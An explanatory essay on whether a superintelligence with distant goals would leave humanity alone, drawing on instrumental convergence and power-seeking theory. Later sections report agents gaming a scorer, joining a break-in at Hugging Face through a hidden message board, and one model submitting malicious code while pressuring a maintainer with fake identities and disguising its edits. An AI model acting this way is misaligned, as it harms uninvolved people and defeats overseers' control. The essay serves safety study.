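# Could an advanced AI pursue its own goals and leave human affairs largely unaffected?

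## What would it mean for an AI to leave people alone?

Some people expect that a sufficiently capable AI would lose interest in human affairs and devote itself to something remote, such as advanced physics or settling other star systems. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Withdrawal is the outcome in which such an AI pursues its own goals and human society carries on largely as before.

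Most writing about the long-run effects of AI deals with two outcomes. In one, AI systems do what people want, and the world changes a great deal as a result. In the other, called takeover, an AI or a group of AIs gains control of the world against human wishes. Withdrawal, in which an AI pursues its own goals and leaves people alone, is a third outcome. The AI's makers have failed, since they presumably did not intend to build a machine that would ignore them, but everyone else suffers little harm. The idea draws on a common intuition that something far cleverer than people would have no reason to bother with them, just as people do not go out of their way to harm insects.

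### What "largely unaffected" requires

The answer depends a good deal on what "largely as before" means. It seems to require at least that people survive, Earth stays habitable, economies keep working, and humans keep control of human institutions.

Survival is the least of these, though people often argue as if it were the only one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose laboratories developed neural-network methods that Google and Apple built into their products, compared humans to ants in an interview with the consulting firm BCG. He said that people take little interest in ants, but that being smarter than ants gives nobody a reason to kill them, and ants still far outnumber humans. This is a fair point about ants in general, but people do destroy ant colonies when they build car parks, and the comparison does not show whether humanity would be like ants in general or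 like one of those colonies.

Even an AI that wasn't on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable without anyone intending it, if it built collectors around the Sun that kept too much sunlight from reaching Earth.

An AI could cause economies to fail in two ways. It might outbid people for electricity, metals and computer chips, or just take them. It might also stop doing work that people had come to rely on. If hospitals and power grids depended on an AI that then switched to studying physics, its departure alone would cause harm, and the harm would be worse the more useful the AI had been.

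Control of human institutions is the hardest condition to check. Disempowerment means humanity's loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems disempower humans entirely and the future has little to do with anything humans value. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a slower version, in which an AI might at first leave people free to decide whatever matters less to it, and narrow that freedom later. In the early years, the AI would appear to have withdrawn from human affairs, so the definition of leaving people alone has to cover more than a few years.

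An AI could leave people alone in this sense and still have some effect on them. If it raised the price of electricity a little, or frightened everybody for a year and then went quiet, it would count as having withdrawn.

Several better-known outcomes resemble withdrawal. An AI that serves people may be entirely benign, but it is deeply involved in their lives, and its goals are in some sense theirs. An AI that rules people kindly might keep them alive, healthy and rich on a pleasant planet, but it would still fail the condition about control. An AI that keeps people in a reserve sets aside a territory for them and decides its boundaries. One difference from withdrawal is how the AI responds when people want something it would rather they did not have, such as a second superintelligence or ships bound for the asteroids it is mining. A ruling AI would forbid it, and an AI that keeps a reserve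 would stop people at the boundary. An AI that has withdrawn would put up with it, move out of the way or bargain. An AI that leaves people alone except for forbidding them to build rivals to it is a borderline case. Many people might accept that arrangement, but strictly it is a light form of rule, because it takes a very important decision away from humans.

### Into space, out of the way, or inward

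In the most familiar picture, the AI leaves the planet. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined this as a young man, as he told Ross Andersen for the 2023 Atlantic profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* He recalled a fear, with about "2 percent of excitement mixed in", that people would create something that far surpassed them and went off to colonize the universe, while humans kept the solar system. Andersen asked whether he meant as a nature reserve. "Exactly," said Altman, and added that the idea "now strikes me as so naive." He gave no reason in that exchange, but said he now expected AI to bring something "like a new kind of society". His earlier picture leaves unclear why humans would keep the solar system. The AI might have gone elsewhere and not care what they do with it, which would be withdrawal. Or it might have set the boundary and be prepared to defend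 it, which would make the solar system a reserve.

Schmidhuber has argued for much longer that AIs would leave Earth, and he has not changed his mind. In a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he pointed out that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He concluded that most AIs would turn to space, where self-replicating robot factories, starting in the asteroid belt, would transform the solar system and then, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy. In a Guardian interview that Axios summarised, he said AIs will "march out to where the resources are". TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he told a United Nations summit in June 2017 that the AI civilization would set its own goals and expand where humans cannot follow.

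Schmidhuber repeated the forecast in May 2026, in a lecture on the future of the universe at a Croatian communications festival, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). He gave a fuller version that July on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). In his account, the turning point is a robot that need not be especially clever but can learn to operate existing machines, because it can then make more of its own kind and improve them. A new civilization would then spread, probably to Mercury first, then through the rest of the solar system and beyond. Schmidhuber also became chief scientific adviser to a Tokyo company working on self-improving AI in September 2026, as Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced.

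It is hard to say whether people would be largely unaffected in Schmidhuber's future. He expects the robot factories to transform the solar system, and he does not explain what would exempt Earth. On the podcast he said that anyone who stays human "for nostalgic reasons" will not be a major decision maker, and that the new beings will do almost all of the "universe-shaping things". That could mean that people go on running Earth while the interesting decisions happen elsewhere, or that they run nothing. In the same conversation he expected ordinary people to own many AIs that make their lives longer and easier, so he seems to expect some AIs to stay and serve people even if others leave.

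An AI could also stay on Earth and keep its footprint small. Željko Švedić, a Croatian entrepreneur, proposed something close to this in a 2015 blog post, *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*. He argued that most conflict between species comes either from competition for the same resources or from behaviour that is irrational in the long run. In his view, a superintelligence would be more rational than people and would need different things, such as polar cold for cooling, a vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for solar panels. It could therefore settle in deserts, the ocean depths or deep space, where people have little use for the territory. Because it does not age, it could also spend several hundred years travelling to a nearby star. Švedić's AI ends up in space too, but his argument applies equally to one that stays on Earth, for example in Antarctica.

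The remaining way for an AI to leave people alone is to withdraw into its own thinking. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined this in *Golem XIV*, a book of fictional lectures by a superintelligent computer, which he began to publish in 1973 and completed in 1981. In the story, the Pentagon builds a series of increasingly capable military computers. The last, Golem, loses interest in war because it finds the military's aims incoherent. It holds back its own development for a time so that it can still talk to people, lectures to them about humanity and itself, and eventually falls silent.

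Another version of the same route is wireheading, in which an agent secures its reward signal or feeling of success directly, without doing what the reward was meant to track. From outside, it might be hard to tell whether a machine was absorbed in thought or in rewarding itself. In either case, it would still be running on hardware in a building whose owner might well want to reclaim the space.

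### Goals, utility and indifference

Which of these futures is likely depends on what the AI wants. An AI "wants" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it reliably picks actions that lead to that outcome rather than others, whether or not it has feelings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence separately from wants, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whatever those goals are.

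A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. A violinist who loves playing has playing as a final goal, and she may want the bus to be on time only so that she can get to rehearsal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes the standard AI example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of a factory AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI pursues everything else, including its own survival, because it helps it make paperclips.

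A utility function represents an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number. Suppose a diner's utility is 10 for curry, 6 for soup and 0 for no lunch. The order of the numbers shows that she prefers curry to soup. Their sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance. A coin toss between curry and no lunch has an average utility of 5, which is less than the 6 for soup, so she takes the soup. An agent doesn't need to have these numbers in mind, since they are just a compact way to describe consistent choices.

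Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to someone or something. A man mowing his lawn is usually indifferent to the clover in it. Clover under the hedge survives because the mower doesn't fit there. If he buys a smaller mower, that clover will die too, even though his attitude to it hasn't changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that a superintelligence would by default be indifferent to human well-being in this sense. Indifference is therefore a poor guide to how an AI would treat people, since that depends on whether they are in its way.

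### Why an AI might hold back

An AI leaves people alone only if it loses no more by doing so than it gains, as measured by its own utility function. Its loss, *L*, comes from forgoing the land, energy and matter that people use. Its gain, *G*, comes from letting people keep them, and includes any trouble it avoids by not trying to take them. There are four broad reasons why *L* ≤ *G* might hold.

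The AI may have no use for Earth, which makes *L* zero or close to it. This is Švedić's reason, and part of Schmidhuber's. Whether an AI has a use for Earth depends on the state of technology as well as on its goal, so an AI that has none now may have one later. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* points out that making paperclips today takes certain metals and leaves other resources unused, but an AI that can improve the technology may learn to make them from a wider range of materials.

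Alternatively, the AI's goal may be satiable, meaning that a finite amount of resources meets it fully. Someone running a bath, for example, turns off the tap when the bath is full, however much water is left in the reservoir. If the AI can get all the resources it needs elsewhere, *L* is again zero.

Some concern for people raises *G*, the other side of the comparison, but it matters whether that concern is final or instrumental. According to Metacast's summary of a 2025 interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, Schmidhuber argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and so would want to protect life. Curiosity is an instrumental reason, though, and may not last. His own 2017 essay expected some AIs to stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". He also doesn't think anyone can ensure that AIs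 have a more lasting concern for people. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he called the attempt to guarantee that there will be only friendly AIs doomed, and expected the goals of AIs to conflict in part with human ones.

Fear of people, or an agreement with them, can also raise *G*. People might be able to damage the AI, switch it off, or offer it something worth more than what it could seize. This effect lasts only while people can still do these things, and a superintelligence that keeps growing stronger has less to fear from them each year.

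Of these, only concern is incompatible with indifference. An indifferent AI might hold back because it is afraid, because it has enough or because Earth is no use to it. But without fear or bargains, it has nothing to put under *G*, and then even a very small *L* is too much. A remote or harmless-sounding goal therefore does not settle whether an AI would leave people alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns Earth into computers to be a little surer of its proof. A 2015 reply to Švedić, World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, objected on more practical grounds that the AI will need a great deal of space and energy before it goes anywhere, and that the people who control both may not be willing to part with them.

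## Why might an AI with a distant goal still want what people use?

An AI whose goal is remote from human life can still need things that people use. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make the most accurate map possible of the Andromeda galaxy. A better map takes more telescopes and computing, which take matter and energy. The map will be worse if someone switches the AI off halfway through or changes its goal to forecasting the weather, so the AI has a reason to keep running and to keep its goal. People could do either of those things, and they could also cut its power supply or build a second AI that competes with it for materials. The AI therefore has a reason to stop people from interfering, even though its goal has nothing to do with them.

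Much the same reasoning applies to other goals, including that of Marvin Minsky's hypothetical machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as resources and self-preservation. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), gave an early argument for it. Omohundro started from the idea that a system with a goal has reason to understand and improve its own workings. A self-improving system would then want to clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and protect that function from tampering. It would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because he expected advanced AI of any design to have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

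In 2012, Nick Bostrom gave the standard form of the argument that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His list, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested in *Instrumental Divergence*, consists of survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, an AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will be considerate in how it acquires resources.

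### A region the AI does not care about

Whether these reasons are strong enough to make an AI disturb people depends on what the AI would have to give up to do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model that takes this into account in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to answer critics such as Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

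In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At every step the agent acts in each region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it assigns to that region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility depends on the state in which each region ends up, and the regions' contributions simply add up:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

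Here *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term has the same value whatever happens there. The agent knows how everything works, and it chooses the plan with the highest total.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, so that every state of that region is equally good to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need resources to get started but eventually replaces them and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent can carry out such a plan in the human region without interfering with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans includes doing so. If the extra resources would let it do even slightly better elsewhere, then every best plan includes taking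 something from the human region, because the agent loses nothing there and gains something elsewhere.

A small example shows how the energy needed for extraction affects what the AI does. The AI has 100 units of energy in a far region, where it is working on its map, and each unit it uses there adds 1 to its utility. People live in a near region that has 10 units. If extracting this energy uses 1 unit, the AI can leave people alone and finish with 100, or strip the region and finish with 100 − 1 + 10 = 109, so it strips the region. If extraction uses 11 units, stripping the region would leave it with 99, so it leaves people alone. The AI is equally indifferent to people in both cases. If better machinery later reduces the energy needed from 11 units to 1, the AI will start taking the region's energy.

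The size of the far region makes no difference. If it held a million units, the AI would still strip the near region, because it would end up with 1,000,009 units instead of 1,000,000. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this answer to Tipler. An agent can take resources both in space and on Earth, so showing that space has more doesn't show that the AI would ignore people. For that, taking Earth's resources would have to use more resources than it would yield, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Living matter holds around 100 million joules per square metre on average, or about ten days' worth of sunlight.

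Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer depends on some simplifications. They assume that extra energy always helps the AI, which would not be true if its goal could be fully satisfied. The agent in their model also acts everywhere at once and cares only about the final state, so work in the human region never delays work on the map. A real AI might have to choose where to send its machines first. The model also leaves out accidents, because nothing the agent does in one region directly changes the state of another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions are not separate and that no real system can find the best plan every time. They still expect a powerful system that comes close to maximising utility to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how.

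### What the AI forgoes and what it gains

With delays and accidents added back in, the comparison becomes the general test *L* ≤ *G*, which weighs what the AI loses by leaving people alone against what it gains. Let *V*(take) be the utility of the AI's best plan that interferes with people, and *V*(leave) the utility of its best plan that does not. Then:

*V*(leave) = *V*(take) − *L* + *G*

*V*(leave) is at least as large as *V*(take) exactly when *L* ≤ *G*.

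Besides the resources people keep, *L* includes time, such as the years an AI might spend fetching metal from asteroids when there is plenty in Earth's crust. It also includes precautions against side effects, such as placing solar collectors where they will not shade the planet. If people might one day switch the AI off, *L* also includes the risk of leaving them free to do so. *L* can therefore be above zero even for an AI that wants nothing on Earth.

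*G* includes the ordinary effort of extracting resources that the AI avoids, as well as the conflict. In the example with two regions, *L* is 10 and *G* is either 1 or 11. Trade with people can add to *G*, but the agent in the regions model trades only while trading brings in more than seizing would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that trading would still bring in more for an AI much more powerful than the whole human race.

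The AI's concern for people protects them only if it is large enough. Suppose that what happens in the near region can matter to the AI by at most 5 units. If it can take 10 units of resources from the region while using up 1, it ends up 9 units better off elsewhere. That is more than the 5 it could lose, so it takes them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved in general that an agent will still strip a region if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

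To leave alone what people use, an AI would also have to care about people as they are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others. If the human region has no weight, the agent burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as enough 0s remain elsewhere to flip. If the region has some weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and flips or burns the others. People who were happy with their own pattern of 0s and 1s will probably lose it in both cases.

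### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the regions model, the agent is assumed to be indifferent to people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated what holds for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

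Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and E is the average. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay or settle in one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

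The theorems are about which actions are optimal. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, while staying switched on leads to several others. Suppose there are three final states, one of which is shutdown. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to them in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, so an agent that cares about the long run avoids it in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring seeking power.

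Turner and colleagues' result covers optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely, and they wrote that it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also built a small environment in which the action that led to more power had only a one-in-three chance of being optimal under random rewards. The theorems bear more directly on avoiding shutdown than on taking land or energy, and an AI could avoid shutdown either by controlling people or by moving out of their reach.

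In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) denies that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged reveals much about any actual agent. An agent acts on the values it has, and learning doesn't assign those values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two actions would make him a robber, but he sees no reason to think he could easily have been one.

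He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, then by the same method of counting, most reward functions favour going there, and the AI would withdraw into its own thinking. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

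Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others, but thought it might be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. For an AI whose goal is already known to be distant, counting rearrangements matters less, because *L* and *G* can in principle be worked out from the goal.

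### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Gallow grants that an AI might have any kind of desire, but he disputes Bostrom's inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to develop better technology. An AI that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt that work to dismantle humanity.

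All of these are drawbacks of taking things, and the test already counts them under *G*, as trouble avoided. But Gallow also makes a formal argument. He imagines drawing an AI's desires at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. In a one-off choice between two acts, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. When one choice leads to others, he found that the AI will often be more likely to keep its desires than to change them, and that it favours options that may bring more choices later. For example, if there are ten prizes in all and it can take today's or wait for tomorrow's, it takes today's only one time in ten. It also somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance.

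Gallow found no general tendency for AIs to seek survival or resources. In one of his examples, an AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. An AI that favours further choices is likely to play roulette. He also doubts that getting rid of people would give an AI more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

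This is a good reason not to treat everything on Bostrom's list as a fixed drive, but it is less reassuring about an AI with a distant goal. Agents usually want resources for later use, which a one-off choice leaves out. Random desires are also a poor model of a distant goal. An AI with random desires will almost certainly care what happens to people, and is as likely to want them undisturbed as the opposite. The AI that wants only a map of Andromeda has no preference either way, so whether it disturbs people depends on whether doing so helps with the map.

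Thorstad makes a related objection about how strongly an AI would want power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity therefore has to show that it will want power enough to override any such values. Thorstad doubts that it will. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research.

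In terms of the test, Thorstad expects the AI's concern for people to make *G* large. That is a reason to doubt that a future AI would be indifferent, but it doesn't help people if an AI turns out to be indifferent anyway. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also fairly weak evidence of how an AI would act on a long project of its own.

### How much power, and over what

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence against both critics. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results that depend partly on chance. Suppose one position lets an agent do everything another does, and more. Whatever its goals, the agent can never do worse in the more powerful position, and with some goals it will do better, so an agent with random goals is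 more likely to choose that position. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will strictly prefer it and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and so get the result its destruction would have brought. Free information also fits, as do money, energy and computing power with more idealisation.

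Real choices usually involve giving something up, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to be happy if it has the veto, and has a 5/6 chance with the boost. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a 1/3 chance with the veto and a 1/2 chance with the boost. Neither position is more powerful for every agent, because which one helps more depends on how many of the outcomes the agent is happy with.

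This matters less for an AI that could gain nearly complete control of events, since it could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney expects most agents to find such control tempting unless seeking it would have serious drawbacks or they could already expect to do very well without it. An AI with most of space to itself might be an exception if Earth would add almost nothing to its map and would be troublesome to take.

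Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends would go along with anyone's suggestion about pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. People and an AI could both have considerable power if they wanted different things and did not need the same materials. A distant goal guarantees that they want different things, but the AI may still need materials that people use.

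### Agents that do not look for the best plan

The arguments so far mostly assume that the AI picks whichever plan achieves its goal best. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned this in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that a system can push towards an outcome without being close to a perfect maximiser of utility. A thermostat does this in a very limited way, and a better one might also control the windows. A far more goal-directed system might build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. Grace accepted that there are pressures to build goal-directed AI, but thought they might produce systems much less goal-directed than that. A weakly goal-directed AI might make a decent map of Andromeda with the equipment it had, without ever considering whether taking apart a city would improve the map.

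Omohundro would answer that self-improving systems tend to become more like maximisers over time. Tarsney doubts a similar argument, that optimisation will weed out agents that do not maximise expected utility. But he expects people to build increasingly agentic systems, because AI that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a different concern, that an AI seeking only a good enough result might get it by building a second AI that pursues the goal much harder.

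Grace may still be right about the systems people will build. But a weakly goal-directed AI that is indifferent to people leaves them alone mainly because it does not search hard for better plans, and a more capable AI is likely to find more such plans even without searching hard.

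## Do today's AI systems keep to themselves when they pursue a narrow goal?

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser. People already run them, though nobody can yet watch a superintelligence pursue a distant goal. When researchers gave some agents no task, the agents mostly wrote about ideas or about themselves. Other agents had narrow technical tasks that concerned nobody outside the test. In July 2026, hundreds of these agents broke into another company's computers, and one tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code.

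### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents, telling each that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the next cycle began from that note. It could also store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who gave short replies.

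Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs, the agent invented a project and worked through it. One agent, which used OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm based on ants' scent trails, in which the ants could also leave warnings. It wrote code to test the algorithm and looked for bugs, although it could not run the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle, but was wrong. In the remaining seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. The choice of model made a large difference. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

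Anthropic had described something similar in May 2025 in the system card for Claude 4, a report it published with the model. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with hardly any instructions, they nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence. The conversations often drifted into thanks, spiritual language and finally near silence.

This looks a little like the fate of the computer in Lem's *Golem XIV*, but it is weak evidence that a capable AI would withdraw into its own thinking. Szeider's agents had no tools for acting on the outside world, so they could do little else. Their instructions also described them as "designed for continuous exploration", which may have steered them towards ideas. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training data and design rather than from real self-awareness. He also used settings that keep a model's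 output from varying much, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence than they seem.

An agent with no goal loses nothing by leaving people alone, so *L* is zero, and its restraint is little evidence of how an AI with a goal would behave.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI saw an early example of an agent working around an obstacle in 2024, when it tested a version of its o1 model on a computer security puzzle. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag, but a bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model found another fault in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the flag from that copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, cites the episode as a sign that training models to solve harder problems also makes them more tenacious. The model didn't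 reach anyone outside OpenAI, though, and OpenAI wrote that its test system had remained secure.

Over several days in July 2026, some agents in another OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test, and obtained private data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. After the break-in, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days.

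*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into with the intended flaw. Agents given one of these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

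Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any of their tasks. They did not submit it right away, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tasks. But OpenAI's scorer did not read the record of the agents' work, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

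To establish the motive, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons: 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in login details or computer systems that the group could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made them, had taken part in the attack. But the behaviour of one of the agents that directed the wider effort to cheat fits this account. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

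None of this required the agents to care about Hugging Face, for good or ill. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful. In terms of the test, *L* was only a small chance of getting useful information, but that was enough because there was very little under *G*. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring them. A third asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search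 of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents' interest in shared login details and systems is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since these help with many tasks. Their attitude to survival fits the prediction less well. Several agents carried out experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others cheat. Some of them reasoned that their own scores were already lost. This supports Gallow's doubts about treating survival as a fixed drive, but it offers outsiders little reassurance, because they had to deal with a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common project.

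The agents also accidentally brought down an internal OpenAI system on 4 July, before the attack, by using it heavily. An AI with no interest in people could disrupt things they depend on in the same way.

### A stranger's software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a smaller case in the same month while testing whether seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous computer security work. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports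 that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent did all this to complete its challenge. It needed the maintainer's approval and treated their judgement as an obstacle. It did not attack AISI's own systems, which it could also reach.

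One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was part of the test, as it often wrote in its reasoning. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of the incident, citing the growing use of models for long, unsupervised tasks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation that could not affect anyone. They started from the progress summary that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet, and let it continue.

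Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. Once the summary contained about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The added information therefore changed the model's answers but not how often it attacked. But when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

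The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

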